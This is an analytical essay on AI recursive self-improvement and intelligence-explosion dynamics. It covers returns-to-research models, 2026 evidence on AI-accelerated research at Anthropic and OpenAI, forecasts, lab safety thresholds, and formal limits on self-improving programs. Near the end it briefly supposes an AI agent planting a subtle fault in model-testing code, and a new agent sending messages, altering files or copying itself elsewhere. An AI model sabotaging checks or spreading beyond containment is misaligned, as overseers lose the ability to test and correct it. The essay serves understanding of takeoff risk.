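Suppose *C* is fixed. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *δC*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, this rate rises with *A*, so each doubling is quicker than the last, whereas if *λ* is smaller, each doubling is slower. The returns to research, *r*, are the ratio *λ*/*β*, and the gain threshold is at *r* = 1.

Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The two definitions agree when research effort grows steadily, because *A* then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort does. Researchers can therefore use records of human research to estimate *r* before AI takes over the research.

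Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when *λ* = *β* but can differ otherwise, so a value from one paper can't be used directly in the other. The table shows two invented cases, using *r* for *λ*/*β* and assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = *λ*/*β* | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Ord's exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β* | 1.2 | 0.9 |
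| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 2^(−0.2), or about 87% | 2^(0.1), or about 107% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | about 3.4 months | about 22 months |
| Time for ten doublings | about 5.8 years | about 13.9 years |

In the left-hand case, the doubling times add up to about 7.7 years however many doublings there are, so *A* becomes infinite at that point. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, would stop the process first.

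In the right-hand case, progress slows but never stops, as in Alexander's example of the mind that edits itself. This differs from a chain with a multiplication factor below 1, whose total is finite. Progress below the gain threshold can be very fast for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

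The model covers only efficiency. Running a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher would add a great deal of labour, but no copy would be more intelligent than the original. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of *r*

Most of the published estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for instance, training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The table gives the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report.

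| Field | *r* | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Covers the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Covers efficiency in using data, not computing power |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | Most do not use deep learning |
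| Linear programming | 1.1 | Most programs do not use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Compares efficiency with growth in US programming jobs and degrees |

Eth and Davidson's own best guess for *r* in AI software is between 1 and 4. They go above the image-recognition figure because the gains from better training methods multiply with those from better scaffolds and fine-tuning, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. AI has also gained abilities that efficiency measures miss, which could plausibly double *r* again. These adjustments are reasonable but much less certain than the figures they multiply. Without them, the most relevant estimate is 1.4, with a range that extends below the threshold.

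The value of *r* must also stay above 1 until AI can do all the research. It will eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason for that limit to lie just above human level. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of 30, while the largest training runs were already close to 10²⁶ in early 2025. If a machine can learn as efficiently as a person, there was room for a roughly hundredfold improvement in efficiency even then.

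### Whether research needs more computing power

All these estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing. The computing power used to train the largest systems had risen about fourfold a year since 2010, which let researchers run more and bigger experiments. Some of the progress that Epoch credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

If half of the progress in image recognition came from more researchers and half from more computing for experiments, the value of *r* for labour alone would be 0.7 instead of 1.4. Adding ever more AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would then leave *r* below the threshold.

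Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers might waste fewer runs on bugs and badly chosen questions, or concentrate on scaffolds and fine-tuning, which need less computing power.

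The weak point, which they acknowledge in a note, is that experiments may have to grow with the systems being studied. If the best model is the size of a future GPT-12, researchers may learn little from an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3 and may need to train something like a GPT-10. If small experiments stay informative, experiments that need less compute could make up for the lack of new chips and *r* could stay near 1.4, but otherwise it could be much closer to 0.7.

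### The last tenth of the work

The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, and automating only 90% of it has a very different effect. Suppose a project needs 100 days of work, of which AI can do 90 and a person has to do the other ten. If AI works ten times as fast as a person, its share takes nine days and the person's share still takes ten, so the project takes 19 days. The table shows how many times faster the project gets.

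| Speed of AI on its share | 90% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 1,000 |

If 90% of AI research is automated, speeding up the AI from 100 to 1,000 times human speed makes research only 8% faster, so better AI contributes almost nothing to developing still better AI. If all of the research is automated, the same improvement makes it ten times faster. Automating the first nine-tenths of the work already brings a large gain, but the feedback weakens sharply unless the last tenth is automated too.

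Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this kind of reasoning to programming. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace the other half, even instant coding would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption that nothing can replace the other half is pessimistic, because researchers with unlimited code can change how they work, for example by running ten quick tests instead of one carefully planned one.

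Eth and Davidson stress a more optimistic implication of the same arithmetic. When AI can do 95% of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. Research could therefore become many times faster before AI can do all of it.

### How long each round takes

A better training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it. The growth equation also omits this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord considers what happens when gains instead arrive in separate rounds, each lasting one generation time.

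If every round takes six months, ten years contain 20 rounds. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite at the end, even if each round squares it. For *A* to approach a vertical asymptote, becoming infinite at a definite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. They would fit if each round took half as long as the last, because six months, three months, six weeks and so on add up to a year.

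Ord proves that an asymptote requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to an infinite one. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they keep getting shorter, but their total length still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are.

A generation time of practically zero is very unlikely, so Ord expects growth that may be faster than exponential for a time but has no asymptote. He describes a plausible course in four phases:

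1. Human research produces steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the loop, the rounds get shorter, and growth speeds up.
3. The rounds reach a minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster. If each round took a week and improved *A* by 10%, *A* would double about every seven weeks.
4. The improvements run out and growth levels off.

Only the second phase is faster than exponential. But the third could be just as dangerous, since even a constant pace of ten years of progress per calendar year would leave little time to react.

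Ord also argues that one good measurement of *r* is enough to determine whether growth will explode if *λ* and *β* are fixed, but that in general the answer depends on the whole future course of the returns and the generation time. For example, if *A* grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and that pattern continued, it would never reach an asymptote, even though the early growth looks like the start of an explosion towards infinity. Ord recommends tracking how the returns are changing and how much shorter the rounds can get, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

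### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a laboratory's loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

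METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

Outsiders can check little of this. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

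The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough to help much at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by a similar amount. That speed-up may therefore come from the same advance in training, which reached Anthropic about a year later.

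This is a serious objection to attributing the whole twofold acceleration to feedback. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. But the objection concerns the timing and size of the break, and METR also had interviews and internal records of how much staff used AI. The most reasonable conclusion is that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that outsiders cannot determine precisely.

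Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker evidence for a takeoff than it seems, because a bottleneck may not show up early. If AI did half of the work instantly, research could go twice as fast even if the other half could not be sped up at all. A bottleneck in the last tenth of the work would not show up until research was going several times faster than it is now.

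AI's gains also look smaller in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI can complete inside companies with extrapolations from METR's benchmark of task lengths. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a doubling of task length on a benchmark may bring a much smaller gain in AI's ability to do the research that improves it.

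Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### OpenAI's break in the trend

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen, measured by log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better.

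overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, and says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) gives an unreleased model's score as 0.732.

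*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the unreleased model's score would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and about two and a half years to reach 0.68.

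This is the sharpest break in any of the 2026 data, but it has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that followed, in about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then use computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and the curve is flat and then steep because the results arrived together.

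The long flat stretch supports this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through later training that this measure does not capture. The post also relays Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small set of test text.

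Two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, did not show the same break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article about a METR research note of 5 December. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Log-perplexity measures prediction without any written reasoning, so a model could get much better at predicting text but improve less on tasks that allow it to reason at length.

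A faster fall in log-perplexity is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement and even weaker evidence that the improvement will sustain itself.

### Forecasts of fully automated research

METR's study had a large effect on forecasters. In August, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its dates had hardly changed. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the dates much earlier. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

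Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity, because some of the extra work is duplicated. In the growth model with *λ* at 0.6, labour has to rise about 2.4-fold.

The update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the best human ones. They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

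They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
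| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because they rely on much of the same information. METR's study influenced them most, and several of the methods start from the same recent acceleration at Anthropic. If *nostalgebraist* is right that much of that acceleration was a one-off change in training, most of these dates would move later together. But most of the simple methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would bring the dates forward.

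In 2025 Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, argued that full automation was probably still decades away, and he doubted that better software alone could set off an intelligence explosion. The growth model is consistent with either forecast. If a few research tasks resist automation, or if experiments need ever more chips, a twofold acceleration in 2026 would be followed by a long wait for any further speedup.

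### Thresholds in the laboratories' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, include thresholds for automated research. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each researcher would. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

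Google DeepMind's framework of the same year had one level for AI that makes progress substantially faster than in the past and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Both companies therefore combined capability thresholds with speeds. Neither definition is a gain threshold, because neither depends on whether the acceleration would cause further acceleration.

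The two signs of OpenAI's "Critical" level could also appear years apart. If AI did 80% of the research almost instantly and people did the rest, research would go five times as fast without any superhuman research agent.

Anthropic has an "early warning" threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Two groups with access to the same private data could therefore disagree about whether models had crossed the threshold months earlier.

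The choice of threshold matters because AI might greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not account for this possibility and relied partly on a small staff survey, so it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), relaying an Ars Technica report. If such a rule applied to every round of the loop, the generation time would be at least 14 days, which would allow at most 26 rounds a year, however capable the models became.

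### Whether there is a sharp crossing

Evidence from 2026 shows acceleration but no sharp crossing of a gain threshold. The best estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is about twofold over roughly a year. OpenAI's curve bends abruptly, but broader indexes do not, and a backlog of human research could explain the bend.

Acceleration alone cannot show that *r* is above 1, because giving more of the work to AI speeds up research whatever the value of *r*. Suppose, for example, that *r* is 0.8 and automation cuts the time for software efficiency to double from ten months to one. Each later doubling would take 7% longer than the one before, so the pace would return to its old level only after 33 doublings and about ten years. For years, progress would look very much like an explosion even though it was slowing. After 33 doublings, software would be more than eight billion times as efficient,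 so physical limits would probably have stopped progress long before then.

The speed of takeoff depends less on exactly when *r* passes 1 than on how much of the research AI can do and how short each round becomes. Both have been changing gradually, which fits Christiano's view of a gradual takeoff better than Yudkowsky's of a sudden one.

Research could still speed up more sharply near full automation. With 90% of the work automated, AI can speed up research at most tenfold. This limit rises to about 11 times at 91%, 20 at 95%, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%, and it disappears at full automation. Steady progress in automating tasks could therefore speed up research only modestly for a long time, with most of the gain coming at the end, especially if the last few tasks all depend on the same missing skill.

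## How rewriting code differs from constructing offspring

When an AI company trains a new model, the old one stays unchanged, so the company can go back to it if the new one is worse. Von Neumann's machine also builds a separate offspring, while Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites its own code.

| Step | Rewriting in place | Constructing offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program chooses a change to its own code | The parent chooses a change to a copy or a description |
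| 2 | It overwrites the old code | It builds a separate program that includes the change |
| 3 | The changed program carries on | The parent still exists and can test the offspring |
| 4 | The changed program chooses the next change | Either of them can choose the next change |

Suppose that 90% of edits are harmful and half of those are fatal, meaning the program can no longer run. A program that rewrites itself without testing then has a 45% chance of destroying itself with each edit. Its chance of surviving ten edits is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. Even if it survives, it will probably be worse than it was, because ten non-fatal edits include on average about eight harmful ones and two helpful ones.

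A parent that makes ten test copies, each with one edit, loses only effort and has a 65% chance of getting at least one improved copy.

Rewriting a program in place remains dangerous even when the edits get better. If 1% of edits are fatal, the program has a 90% chance of surviving ten edits, a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand. A long chain of improvements therefore needs either almost perfect edits or a way to undo fatal ones.

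Keeping the parent version helps only if the tests are good. Suppose harmful copies outnumber helpful ones nine to one, and a test passes every helpful copy and one in twenty of the harmful ones. Then 31% of the copies that pass are harmful. Yampolskiy worries that bugs too slight to affect performance could build up over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its own successors. By then the parent may have the same bugs, in which case someone would have to go back to a much older version.

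Construction makes it less likely that an accident will end a chain of improvements, but neither operation determines the multiplication factor *k*.

### Keeping the description apart from the machine

Von Neumann's machine builds its offspring from a separate description. *Who Needs Genomes?*, by McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, contrasts this with "template" reproduction, in which something copies the parent directly, as a photocopier copies a page. It gives two of von Neumann's reasons for using a description. Copying a live machine directly risks disturbing it, and a copier has to reach every component but can't get inside a solid machine without taking it apart.

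Software has neither problem. In Tierra, a simulated world of competing programs like Avida, even the most complex programs can reproduce by direct copying.

A separate description may still have an advantage, because the way a machine reads it can evolve. Von Neumann said that changing the constructor's description makes the offspring sterile, but McMullin and colleagues think this is usually, not always, true. They put a program into Tierra that decoded its description with a lookup table, which the description also encoded. Some descendants had a different table and could still reproduce. The original program could not build one of these descendants from that descendant's description, because it read the same symbols differently. The changes were too simple to matter much for evolution, but they show that a constructor can change and still work.

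A change to the constructor takes an extra generation to test. The old constructor builds the first offspring that has the new one, so a fault may not appear until that offspring builds something itself. An AI agent that edits its own editing tool has the same problem, so the Darwin Gödel Machine checks that each new agent can still edit code before adding it to the archive.

### Whether the maker has to understand what it makes

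A constructor doesn't need to understand its instructions. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on self-replicating factories for the Moon, gives the example of a virus, which supplies its own DNA to a cell. The cell then builds new viruses until it bursts.

Choosing a good change is harder than carrying one out. Random changes require no understanding, but nearly all of them are useless or harmful. A designer can avoid many of the bad ones if it knows something about how the program works. Yampolskiy suggests that a system may be too complex for itself to understand, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. He adds that the difficulty of understanding itself may grow faster than the system's intelligence, so a system that understood itself at the start could lose that ability as it improved.

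This obstacle applies equally to a program that rewrites itself and to one that designs offspring. It is less serious when a program's parts are separate, because a programmer can speed up a sorting routine without understanding the rest of the program. Testing can also take the place of understanding. People train neural networks whose workings they don't understand, and find out what the networks can do by testing them.

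*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists the broader objection that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. The developers of AlphaGo Zero are a counterexample in one subject, Go, because they built a program that plays it far better than they do and could confirm this by counting its wins.

Yampolskiy offers a more formal version. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But by this reasoning, a program can already do anything it might ever become able to do, and a newborn baby can already do advanced mathematics. People usually call a system improved when it can now do something it could not have done as soon or with as few resources before.

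The objection is stronger when it concerns testing for general intelligence. Mahoney points out that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two successors when one is better at chess and the other at poker. A system designed to increase its own general intelligence may lack the clear measure of success that a Go program has.

### Myhill's machines that prove more theorems

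In 1964, the logician John Myhill gave an example of open-ended improvement through constructing offspring. He described a machine that builds a second machine, which builds a third, and so on, where each new machine can prove more theorems than its parent.

One way to get such a series uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Let the first machine prove theorems from axioms *T*₀. It builds a second machine with one more axiom:

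*T*₁ = *T*₀ + "*T*₀ is consistent".

If *T*₀ is consistent, the first machine can't prove the new axiom, but the second starts with it. The second machine then builds a third with the further axiom that *T*₁ is consistent, and the series can continue indefinitely. If all the axioms in *T*₀ are true, so are all the later ones.

This refutes the claim that a machine can never build one more capable than itself in any sense. But it is a poor model of an intelligence explosion, because every machine makes the same mechanical change, and the thousandth is no better than the first at finding a change worth making. Most of the extra theorems would also be of little use for improving software.

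### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is the clearest theoretical example of a program that rewrites itself in place. It has no parent to fall back on, so it relies on proof. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its knowledge of its surroundings, and a utility function that scores its performance. One part of the program interacts with the outside world while another searches for proofs.

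The machine changes its code only when it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search includes the option of making any other change it might find later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, given the axioms, the machine never accepts a small gain now if it would lose a larger expected gain by doing so. The machine can rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, if it proves that the rewrite helps.

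If the axioms are true, the earlier calculation about fatal edits no longer applies, because the machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. But it may never change at all. Proving that a sorting routine will run faster is feasible, but proving that a new way of training a neural network will do better in the real world usually isn't. Rice's theorem makes this harder, because it shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The machine could still prove things about programs designed to be easy to analyse.

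The Gödel machine is therefore a safe design for self-improvement, but there is little reason to expect a fast takeoff from it. The later Darwin Gödel Machine neither requires the proofs nor rewrites its code in place.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor

When von Neumann's machine reproduces without errors, its offspring inherit whatever behaviour its description specifies. A self-improving program that writes a new kind of successor also has to make sure that the successor will pursue the same aims by different means. Yampolskiy asks whether some code, such as the goals and the part that checks changes, should stay the same in every generation, like the stretches of DNA that many related species share. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists a "parent-child problem" among the difficulties of self-improvement.

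Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors similar to themselves, like repeated tiles on a floor. An agent might act only when it can prove from axioms *T* that the action will achieve its goal. Such an agent might consider building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms.

The parent can't predict everything the successor will do, only that it will take an action when *T* proves that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the parent must therefore infer that an action achieves the goal from the fact that *T* proves it does.

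Löb's theorem shows that a consistent *T* cannot allow this step for every statement. By the theorem, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves a statement, then the statement is true", then *T* can prove the statement itself. If *T* could prove this conditional for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and so could prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent agent of this kind can trust its own axioms in the way it needs to.

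The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the parent's axioms are a weaker set plus the statement that everything the weaker set proves is true. The parent can then trust a successor that uses the weaker set, but that successor can trust only one with still weaker axioms. An agent that starts with ten such layers can start a chain of ten successors, the last of which can't approve any. Myhill's machines instead get stronger with each generation, because each offspring adds an axiom that its parent could not prove.

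A program that rewrites itself in place faces the same obstacle, because the rewritten program is also a successor whose future decisions the old program has to trust. The obstacle probably also limits a Gödel machine, at least when it evaluates a general change to its own proof searcher. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, but each had drawbacks.

The difficulty arises because the agent demands a proof. An agent that accepts 99% confidence based on tests can build a successor as powerful as itself, as people do when they train a new model, but it has to accept some risk in each generation. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of preserving the agent's aims, the chance that they survive a hundred generations is about 37%.

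### How much information a closed program can gain

Another formal argument concerns algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic information in a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain very little because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually contain a great deal because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

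In 2008 Mahoney wrote a draft paper on programs that improve themselves without information from outside. According to Yampolskiy, he proved that after *n* rounds such a program contains at most on the order of log *n* of algorithmic information. To reproduce the *n*th program, one needs only the first program and the number *n*, because one can run the first, then the program it produces, and so on until the count reaches *n*. So

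information in program *n* ≤ information in program 1 + about log₂ *n* + a constant.

A million rounds can therefore add only about 20 bits, less than the storage needed for three letters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

Mahoney's list of objections includes the stronger claim that a machine can't produce another with more algorithmic information than its own. In a mailing-list discussion that McCabe (2008) quotes, Peter de Blanc shows that this is false by imagining a machine that copies itself and adds one to a serial number. Only finitely many machines have no more information than the first, so the endless series of copies must eventually include one with more. The first copy to exceed that limit has a parent that does not, so it has more information than its parent.

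De Blanc's machine gains information without getting better at anything. A system can also become more capable while gaining little or no information. McCabe points out that a billion computers are far more useful than one but contain not much more algorithmic information, since a short program can specify the repetition. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints out the winner. Even a very capable winner would contain no more algorithmic information than the program.

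Gains in speed don't require much information either. You can check that a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number, but you can stop at the square root. For a number near a trillion, that means about a million divisions instead of a trillion. A closed program could discover this shortcut by itself, and writing it down takes only a few extra symbols. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* also argues that a program can improve by finding a faster program that does the same thing. AlphaGo Zero, which learned with almost no outside information, is a practical example.

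Most real systems aren't closed. In a discussion of his draft quoted by Denis (2008), Mahoney excludes machine learning, human education and evolution from his definition of self-improvement, partly because they use information that wasn't available at the start. An agent that tests its code on outside problems can gain up to one bit from each pass or fail, so a thousand results could give it up to a thousand bits. A closed program could gain only about ten bits in a thousand rounds. Training on new text can supply far more.

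The argument does limit a program with no outside information, which can't learn facts about the world that don't follow from what it started with. Yudkowsky also accepts that some mathematical problems would remain beyond such a program. But Myhill's machines fit within Mahoney's limit while proving more theorems in every generation, so the limit doesn't force ability to level off. Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, asked in a 1961 lecture whether machines could reproduce and evolve into better ones. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he saw no fundamental argument against this.

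### Which operation modern systems use

| System | What happens to the old version | Where its description is | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive of agent variants | It stays in the archive | In its own code | Construction |
| STOP, which keeps one improver at a time | The next version takes its place | In its own code | Closer to rewriting |
| Model that edits its own weights | The new weights overwrite it, unless someone saves a copy | Nowhere apart from the weights | Rewriting |
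| Laboratory that trains a new model | It stays available | In the training code, data and settings | Construction |

The Darwin Gödel Machine constructs offspring by direct copying, with no separate description to decode. Keeping the parents seems to matter a lot, since the system hardly improved without its archive. STOP edits code in much the same way but doesn't keep earlier improvers.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. When training continues on an existing model, each step overwrites the weights with slightly different ones, so it is a small rewrite in place. These changes are directed, because the training method calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Developers also save copies of the weights during training. But if a model kept changing its own weights while in use, and nobody saved the old ones, a bad change could be permanent.

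A laboratory that trains a new model from scratch is constructing offspring. This is closer to von Neumann's scheme than an archive of agents is, because the model's description is separate from the working machine. It still differs from his scheme in two large ways. First, the description doesn't specify each weight, since most of the values come from the data. This resembles von Neumann's view of genes as a few general cues. Second, the new model doesn't carry the full description with it. The laboratory keeps the training code and data, and the model can't reproduce without them and a data centre.

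A laboratory also has to train the desired aims into every new model. A successor can therefore differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody chose, even if the laboratory used almost the same methods to train both.

The company as a whole, however, mostly rewrites itself in place, changing its shared code, tools and procedures while its staff and AI agents are using them. If an agent introduced a subtle fault into the code that tests new models, the fault could affect the choice of every later model until someone noticed, even though the company has saved copies of older models.

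### Whether the distinction matters for software

Some writers see little difference between a program that rewrites itself and one that writes another program. In reply to Mahoney's draft, Denis argued that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because a computer treats program and data alike. Mahoney agreed that one can't distinguish the two, and conceded that, under his own definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program that would produce better results given more time. *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* adds that a program may store its goals and some of its methods as data, so it might improve itself without changing any code.

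Formal definitions also tend not to distinguish rewriting code from constructing offspring. Wang (2018) treats self-improvement as a sequence of programs in which each generates the next, and Mahoney's definition has the same form. Neither definition depends on whether the old program still exists.

Rewriting code and constructing offspring are different mechanisms, but a program can easily switch between them. A program that saves a copy of itself before each edit is constructing offspring. If it deletes the old version as soon as the new one starts, it is back to rewriting. Whether the old version survives until something has tested the new one matters much more than which mechanism the program uses. A physical machine can't keep a spare copy as easily, because it must first find and assemble all the parts.

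Even for software, keeping the parent is a safeguard only while someone can still discard the offspring. Deleting a faulty new agent is enough if it has stayed on a test computer, but if it has already sent messages, changed other people's files or copied itself elsewhere, the damage remains even though the parent is unharmed.

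## Whether von Neumann's threshold is a precedent for AI takeoff

Von Neumann's machine can build anything it has a description of, but it doesn't search for better ones. In the two lectures that introduced his threshold, von Neumann did not apply it to programs that make themselves more intelligent. Other writers made that connection, usually in a sentence or two.

### Who made the connection

In a September 1952 talk, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch retold von Neumann's argument and added a step. He had heard the Hixon lecture four years earlier and spoken in the discussion after it. In his version, the machine includes a general-purpose computer, so he considered it "inherently capable of learning" and therefore able to build other machines "better adapted to its environment".

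A general-purpose computer can run a learning program, but someone has to write the program. McCulloch sketched one that would learn chess by playing, keeping the internal settings that led to success and disrupting those that led to failure. Von Neumann's constructor, copier and control do nothing like this, so a designer would have to add the learning program as an extra component.

McCulloch applied the argument to the past, suggesting that humans descend from a line of ever simpler "robots" going back to "the primordial slime". He did not predict a runaway. His talk was mainly about how machines that play games together could come to follow rules. The machines he described would be better adapted to their surroundings, but he did not claim that they would be better at designing machines, which a takeoff requires.

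Neither Good nor Yudkowsky relies on von Neumann's threshold. Good's argument starts from a machine that designs machines better than people do, and Yudkowsky's from an AI that improves its own way of thinking. Neither needs a constructor that works from descriptions. Good wrote of a "critical size" in 1959, ten years after von Neumann's Illinois lectures, but Turing had already used the phrase in 1950. Von Neumann, Turing and Good could all have taken it from reactor physics.

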